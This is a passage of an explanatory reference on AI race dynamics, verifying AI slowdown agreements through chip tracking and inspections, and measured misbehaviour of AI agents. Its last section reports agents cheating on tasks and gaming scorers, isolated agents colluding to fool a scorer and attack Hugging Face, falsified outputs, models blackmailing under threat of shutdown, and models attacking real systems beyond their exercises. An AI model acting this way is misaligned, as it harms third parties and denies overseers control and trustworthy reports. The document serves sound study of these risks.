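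The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state chooses only once and that both expect the same losses, which excludes cases where one state is more optimistic than the other.

They argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite the creation of safety institutes and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This shows that officials took the danger more seriously than before, but not that any government would pay more than a safe win is worth to avoid it. Bessent's refusal to consider a pause in September 2026 suggests that at least one important official didn't see the choice that way. (Two of the paper's contributors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which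 campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

### The suicide region

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents the bleakest of these models. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy it takes the whole prize. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 5, deploying subtracts 1, and ruin subtracts 20 from each player. The AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and a 20% chance of causing ruin. The player who deploys first expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1. The player who comes second gets no prize and expects −0.2 × 20 = −4. Both players rush because each expects to lose less by deploying first than by coming second.

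Making ruin worse doesn't remove the incentive to deploy first. If the loss from ruin is 100 instead of 20, the payoffs become −17 and −20, and deploying first is still better by 3 because the larger loss lowers both payoffs equally. In this example, a player prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25, but with a loss of 20, deploying is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between those values the suicide region. A loss of 100 raises its upper end to 26.25.

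Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, wouldn't stop the race by itself. It might convince both players that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but that loss cancels out when they decide whether to race. It could even speed up a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If a player believes its AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance, going first lowers the chance of ruin from 30% to 20%. That adds 2 to the benefit of deploying if ruin is a loss of 20, and 4 if it is a loss of 40. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and he thinks Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified racing in roughly this way.

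An accident may also make both players less confident that their own AI is aligned, though. If they came to think the chance was only 40%, the prize would have to be worth 2.5 instead of 1.25 before they rushed, so the accident would modestly discourage rushing.

A bigger limitation is that Tan compares only going first with going second. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −1. Tan omits this case because he is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. On that assumption his result is correct, and it also holds in Papenhausen's game. Against a rival who is certain to build, building beats pausing by (1 − p) × W, however bad doom is. A warning shot could still matter if it made each side believe the other was now willing to stop.

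Tan proposes changing the payoffs by having developers post collateral, which they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. To make each developer as careful as someone who counted both developers' losses, the collateral would have to be twice each developer's loss from ruin, which he admits is impossible when the ruin is global. A smaller sum would still help, and could be enough for disasters that people survive.

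Governments could also require the winner to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 44% of it to produce the same caution. Sharing reduces the motive to rush, and Tan thinks it would complement collateral. But nobody could force a country with a decisive lead to share, so the players would need to trust each other's promises to do so before they slowed down.

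### Where the models part

Much of the disagreement comes from what a player expects to happen if it holds back. In Tan's model, a player expects its rival to deploy anyway. In Papenhausen's, a player that holds back may find that nobody builds, and in the moratorium model a state may even win safely. A government convinced that its rival will never stop can therefore accept everything Papenhausen says about how bad doom would be and still race.

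The models also depend on whether an extra racer adds to the danger. Papenhausen and Tan both assume that only the winner's AI can cause doom, so a player who stays out of a race that is already happening makes nobody safer. The result changes if the loser's AI is just as likely to cause doom, independently of the winner's. If the rival's AI turns out to be aligned, a player who paused loses W. In that case, a player who also built has an even chance of winning or losing, but adds a chance p of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building loses 9pW on average, so pausing is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%, even against a rival who is certain to build. Papenhausen mentions this possibility in a reply to a reader. The assumption fits a world in which an aligned superintelligence can't reliably stop a misaligned one that comes later.

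War is another danger that depends on how many countries race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers. They call this a trust dilemma and think cooperation is the better strategy. A country that pauses gives its rival less reason to attack, so this danger doesn't cancel out as Tan's does.

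But the possibility of attack can also make things worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the stable outcome, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play and preemptive strikes intensify the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

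Perhaps the most important difference between the models is whether the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits for as long as they avoid disaster, so a firm that cheats faces its rival's response. Tan's race ends when somebody deploys, and nobody can punish the winner afterwards.

Abraham and colleagues model a case in between, where two countries choose their pace each round and AI that ends the race may arrive in any round. This example uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this reference, plus invented earnings for each round in which that AI doesn't arrive: 1 each if both countries develop steadily, 0.8 each if both accelerate, and 1.2 for a country that accelerates alone. If each country threatens to accelerate forever once the other does, an agreement to develop steadily holds as long as the chance of the race ending in any round is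 below 50%. Above that, the race is too likely to end before the punishment matters.

Tan likewise expects good monitoring to slow a race while the rivals are far from deployment, but to make them rush when one of them gets close. If a short lead in recursive self-improvement would be decisive, rivals who want a deal should make it before either thinks the race is nearly over. If leads matter more gradually, as they do among companies selling similar products, each side has more time to see what the other is doing and respond.

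## Whether a slowdown could be checked and enforced

A country can respond to a rival's cheating only if it notices in time. Algorithms and trained models are easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Most proposals for checking a slowdown therefore begin with the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into tracking newly made chips, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure nobody misuses the ones under supervision. Checking some rules would also require inspecting the companies themselves, because counting chips doesn't reveal what a company's unreleased models can do.

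### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest part to track. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could register every new chip as it leaves the factory, because there are only a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, partly because governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

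Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for. Scott Alexander expects inspectors to find 98.5% of all chips, which would still leave about 300,000 of today's stock missing.

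Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building that small. With 1,000 chips, it needs only chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

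Small clusters matter if the limits are strict. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 1,000 of them would reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about a month, and 100 would reach it in less than ten months. MIRI wants every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be supervised. Inspectors won't find clusters that small by satellite, so they would have to rely on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

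Inspectors also have to confirm that registered chips stay where their owners say they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce in about a year. In one, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the exchange. If the exchange takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The method would cost under $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. It can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, though, and anyone who took control of the server could fake the timing.

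Inspectors could also pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner a day or two to deliver them to a nearby embassy. A request for 30 chips would include at least one missing chip 96% of the time if the owner had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, but only 26% of the time if it had sold a hundredth.

Visiting the data centre is a stronger check, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working copies bearing serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company being inspected submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance. When inspectors arrive, they should check the people they meet against that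 list, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines run.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A cloud provider has records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long, how they were connected and how much power they drew. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can use such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a training run between providers, each of which would see only a small job unless they compared records. For example, the open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which somebody could in theory have divided into 58 jobs of 10²² each.

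Companies that own their data centres could declare their training runs and let inspectors test the declarations. During training, the company would save copies of the model at regular intervals and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would choose an interval, repeat the training from the earlier copy and check whether they got the later one. They would also add up the computation in all the declared runs and compare it with the data centre's power use. A large difference would suggest that the chips had been doing something else.

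A developer wouldn't want to give its models to a rival's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, proposes installing special verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could run tests without revealing the private data. Both governments would still have to satisfy themselves that nobody had hidden a back door in that equipment.

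*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to catch violations, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

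Detecting cheating through whistleblowers requires no new technology, but it depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person on a hidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that someone does is 87%. If AI systems do most of the research and only 20 people are involved, the chance falls to 18%. Automating research could therefore make cheating both faster and harder to detect.

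### Evaluators inside the companies

Even perfect records of a company's chips wouldn't show whether it was using an unreleased model to design the next one. That matters because hidden progress can undermine an agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh found in their model of pacing. The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November would require a company with a significantly more capable new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Somebody with access to the company's internal systems would have to check that it had waited.

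Checking a slowdown would be one job for the embedded evaluators Amodei wants at every frontier developer. In his September essay, he says they should examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, report incidents, and confirm that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators of this kind.

Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, who have a mixed record. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found serious weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An evaluator who can see a dangerous training run but can't stop it might have the same problem.

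Evaluators at American companies also reveal nothing about Chinese companies. Under a treaty, China would have to admit evaluators the United States trusted, and each government would probably suspect the other's evaluators of stealing secrets. Embedded evaluators therefore look much more useful for a national law than for a treaty, at least at first.

### What exists today

Ansari gives the most detailed recent assessment of which tools are ready, sorting 20 of them by how much work they still need. Some tools have versions in more than one group, and the table lists examples.

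| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proofs of what a training run did, off-switches in chips |
| Only an idea | Training runs that can't start until several governments approve them cryptographically |

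The tools that a treaty most needs are mostly in the lower half. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop counters and similar devices, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The deal in the AI Futures Project's Plan A begins earlier, in 2029.

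Alexander's estimate that monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years may still be right for simpler equipment. Baker and colleagues think companies could fit some external devices to existing chips, but they expect that determined governments could evade both these devices and on-chip features until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspections, records, informants and spies.

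Those tools are better suited to a complete halt than to a careful slowdown, because it is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to work out what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off a whole data centre as the fallback when monitoring fails. But the same chips serve more than a billion AI users, so it would be very hard to get companies and governments to accept a complete halt.

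### Why the checks get weaker

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, which makes a project easier to hide. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 H100 chips. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a project that needed a cluster of that size would need only 1,000 chips. MIRI's governance team thinks a sixtyfold improvement in a year is possible, which would let the project fit in two shipping containers.

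The chips may not have to be in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models across several continents using ordinary internet connections. These models had up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one run, the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so inspectors would have had little traffic to notice. Nobody knows whether this can work for the most advanced models.

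A developer can also get around a limit on the size of new training runs. It might train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. It could use more computation each time an existing model answers, which improves the answers without more training. Or it could adapt an existing model, usually with less than 1% of the computation originally used to train it. The limit misses much of this, which is a reason to evaluate what models can do as well as how developers made them.

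Limits on research could slow the decline, but research is harder to observe than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Inspectors could watch those people and their experiments. This would work less well if AI systems took over the research, although those systems would still have to run on chips.

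A pause agreement weakens as computing power grows, even if neither side breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together when one is six months ahead. Both keep adding chips. If the country behind secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waits a year to cheat, it takes 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it takes 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond the longer the pause lasts, so it has to pay for more monitoring.

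In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries could never start one. A shared commitment to safety research would extend the agreement from about 19 months to about 25. A freeze on new chips should help too, since growth in computing power makes cheating faster.

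These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Deterrence requires surprisingly little monitoring. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough, because a country that is caught loses much of what it would have gained from the agreement. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Someone who thinks a secret superintelligence would be a disaster would want far better odds, even if both governments were rational.

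### How much of a lead there is to spend

If China doesn't agree to slow down, democracies have to decide how far they can slow down without it. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and added in November that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Under these conditions, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Raschka's December comparison put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap about twice as long for cybersecurity. Both compare publicly available models. Either side may have stronger unreleased models, so the real lead could be longer or shorter.

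The size of the lead over China would already matter for Amodei's proposed waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If China kept its present pace, that delay would use up a three-month lead but not one of six or seven months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would, if it continued, cause a delay of about four weeks, which is shorter than either lead.

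A complete stop might last longer than the lead itself, because a country that is catching up can copy the leader only while the leader has something new to copy. In a simplified version of Gan's model, the length of time a halted leader stays ahead depends on how much of its rival's progress comes from copying. Applying Gan's ratios to the two estimates gives:

| Share of the rival's progress from copying | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 7-month lead |
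|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 58% | 4.5 months | 9 months | 10.5 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 94% | 9 months | 18 months | 21 months |

Amodei wants one or two extra years. If the United States stopped alone with a three-month lead, it would gain less than one year. With a lead of six or seven months, it could gain about one year if 80% of China's progress came from copying. It couldn't gain two years in any of these cases, and stopping would use up its whole lead.

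Slowing down could work better than stopping. In Gan's main example, where the lead is six months, the rival's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's when both have equally capable AI. A leader that slows down but stays faster than that remains ahead, and could stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to about 47. If rivals depend heavily on the leader, slowing the leader also slows them, so Amodei's limit is too strict.

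Nobody has measured how heavily foreign developers depend on American work. Gan gets the 13% by assuming that a halted leader would stay ahead for a year. The newsletter post *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from publicly available American models. If the share is high, the post argues, the United States might slow frontier development nearly as well alone as through a global agreement, and much sooner.

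Lifland instead concludes from the short lead that an agreement with China is probably necessary, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

A lead in test scores may also matter less than its defenders assume. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and alliances. If being a few months ahead wouldn't decide anything, democracies could give up more of their lead than Amodei allows.

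### Export controls

The United States can try to lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and warns against giving it away.

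Existing export controls seem to restrict China's chip supply, despite smuggling through other countries. But Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so China has at least a partial substitute. Ansari cites a model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own chip industry, while loose ones are easy to evade. Growth in China's chip industry would affect verification as well as the lead. Counting chips is practical because few factories make them, and it would become much harder if China built many factories that foreign inspectors couldn't enter.

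Chip export controls may also make an agreement harder to negotiate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach risks conflict with China and undermines progress towards a global safety framework. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the controls. That could work if an offer to relax them later persuades China to accept inspections, but China may see little point in letting in foreign inspectors while it still can't buy the chips.

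Better verification could ease that conflict. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how a customer used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as practice for enforcing a treaty, since treaty inspectors would use many of the same methods. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. But the agency that enforces export controls is short of staff and modern technology, and Avellar and Grunewald don't expect the $450 million requested for it in 2027 to solve the problem.

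### Threatening a rival's data centres

A more forceful way to stop a rival is to threaten to wreck its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state making a dangerous bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. MIRI's draft agreement also allows attacks as a last resort, but under a treaty that specifies in advance what is forbidden.

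Threatening to attack a rival's data centres is an attractive way to enforce a slowdown because it doesn't require the rival's consent. A frontier data centre is large, expensive and hard to protect completely, and even a temporary outage could delay work by months. If both countries believed that a sprint towards superintelligence would bring an attack, neither would gain much by trying.

But the threat of sabotage requires nearly as much information as a treaty, and the countries would have to get it without inspectors. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the dangerous system existed, based on guesses about a rival's software. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. A country might attack a harmless project or miss the dangerous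 one. The threat would also encourage both sides to bury their data centres or scatter their chips, which would make later inspections harder.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that a country might start a preventive war if it believed its rival's AI would soon let the rival dominate it. They still think carefully designed deterrence may have a place alongside cooperation. Threatening to resume one's own development is milder than threatening an air strike, and probably more believable. Gan's agreement uses that milder threat, but the threat works only if the cheating is discovered before the cheater has an unbeatable lead.

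### Earlier agreements

Nuclear arms control offers some hope, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons while remaining enemies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present race with the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente built on AI arms control. But missiles were big enough to count, and, as Aschenbrenner noted, a few hidden weapons would have changed little. A bomb also needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, while the computation needed for a given AI model keeps falling. However, only a handful of companies make the world's advanced chips, so inspectors would have an unusually good place to start.

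In the talks that led to the 1963 test-ban treaty, the Soviet Union offered two or three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a technical estimate. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks. An AI agreement might similarly cover giant data centres and leave out small clusters or research inside companies.

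Checking only what a country declares can also fail. In the late 1980s, international nuclear inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Afterwards they began using a much wider range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities. A hidden data centre would pose the same problem, so an accurate count of declared chips wouldn't be enough.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons in 1972 but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it disguised as civilian research. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after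 a senior scientist defected in 1989.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) argues that an arms control agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". The Soviet case supports this, and suggests that whistleblowers may be much rarer in a closed state than the 1% a year in the earlier example. Big AI projects are easier to detect than germ laboratories because they need a lot of power and equipment. But the Soviet Union hid its weapons programme behind ordinary research, and a forbidden training run could be hidden behind ordinary AI services in the same way.

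Countries had much more success with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. Industry could replace the chemicals, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

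An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by denying advanced chips to countries that refused to join. The protocol's other advantages would be harder to reproduce. Frontier AI has no safer substitute that is equally profitable, and a secret training run can't be detected by sampling the air, as CFC production can. A company that broke an AI agreement might also gain power over the rest of the world, which no company could have done by making CFCs.

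Restraint on human cloning has lasted without inspectors or a binding worldwide ban, even though a small laboratory might be able to attempt it. Producing gene-edited babies is a related taboo, and China imprisoned one of its scientists, He Jiankui, after he announced in 2018 that he had done it. Most people found human cloning repugnant, early attempts would probably have harmed the children, and any advantage to a country would have taken decades to appear.

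Cloning and biological weapons both involve laboratory work that outsiders can hardly see, yet restraint held for cloning and failed for biological weapons. The main difference seems to be that the Soviet government wanted the weapons, while no government had much use for clones. Governments and companies want powerful AI at least as much as the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, so inspections matter much more for AI than they did for cloning. Inspectors also have a better chance of finding violations in AI than in laboratory work, as long as frontier AI needs enormous data centres.

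## How hard alignment has proved and what more time would buy

At most, inspections could give people more time. The value of that time depends on how hard alignment is and how much researchers would learn in an extra year. Until recently, people argued about this mostly from theory. Now that AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, researchers can count how often the agents misbehave.

### How often agents cheat

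The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes its design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

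Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
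| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated the least, so cheating does not simply increase with capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar view from its own tests, concluding that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how much a model cheats, The Decoder reports.

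Google has plenty of money and chips, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain its results. OpenAI and Anthropic may have better methods for this problem, or they may have worked harder on it. The test doesn't measure what each company did or spent, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, someone already knows how to prevent most of the cheating that the test detects. For the developers at the bottom of the table, the main obstacle is probably adopting good methods rather than inventing them, and a race can make companies less willing to adopt them.

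The ranking is only approximate. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so luck may have decided the order of the best models. A developer can also do well on one problem and badly on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at ignoring malicious instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.)

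Even the lowest rate, 0.8% of tasks, is high for an agent that works all day. If each task is independent, the agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Cheating can also lead to worse behaviour. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

Agents seem to cheat more when the task is hacking. AISI ran several models through hacking exercises 475 times each and found cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The gap between the two OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI also found that the models, when asked afterwards, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

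Clear instructions reduce cheating without any change to the model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks each under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% when the instructions listed what was forbidden and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning.

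Training can make a larger difference. Researchers measured how often models broke the written principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Before Anthropic began training models specifically on those principles, the rate was about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5. It then fell to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had no reason to train on Anthropic's principles, broke them 15% of the time. So general improvements in training seem to have removed about half the violations, and targeted training removed most of the rest.

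### Fixing one failure and finding others

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where the model learned that it might be shut down. The model tried blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Other developers' models behaved similarly.

Anthropic later blamed Claude's blackmail threats on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company says its newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But in July 2026 a follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog described other failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

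Going from 96% to nearly zero in about a year is fast progress on a behaviour that had looked alarming. But researchers already knew how to test for that behaviour, and developers had not anticipated most of the incidents of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident is the July hacking by OpenAI's agents, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did.

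METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated but found a way to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. They believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer reached by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

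The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained output that agents had falsified, though every case they saw was a small trial. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

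The attack is poor evidence that AI systems have secret plans against their makers, because the agents were trying to pass a test. Chasing a score in unintended ways is one of the oldest known problems in alignment. It was dangerous here because hundreds of capable agents did it together for days. A developer that tested agents one at a time could easily miss that kind of group behavior.

It is harder to say what the attack shows about how difficult alignment is. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model that did most of the hacking was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so their findings can't settle whether a more careful company could have prevented the attack with existing methods or whether no existing method would have worked.

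### Claude on real systems

Anthropic's models broke into real systems too. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents from hacking exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access but an outside partner had connected it by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack after realising that the systems were real, but the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode.

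In July Anthropic described the incidents known by then as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation six weeks later, after researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm, but kept going until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what had happened.

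When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would take such an action against a real company.

AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases outside hacking exercises, in which Claude got around restrictions and submitted a form it shouldn't have on real websites, with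 minimal effects.

In the hacking exercises, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. Those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied closely, but the company's pre-release tests had not revealed this degree of misalignment. Developers also rely on monitors to catch what testing misses, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

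### Whether the problem is yielding

Amodei is among the more hopeful. He wrote in his November essay that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

Mowshowitz replied in December that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He describes Amodei's view as a belief that AI companies can make the risks acceptable by operating well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Yudkowsky and Soares were far more pessimistic in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

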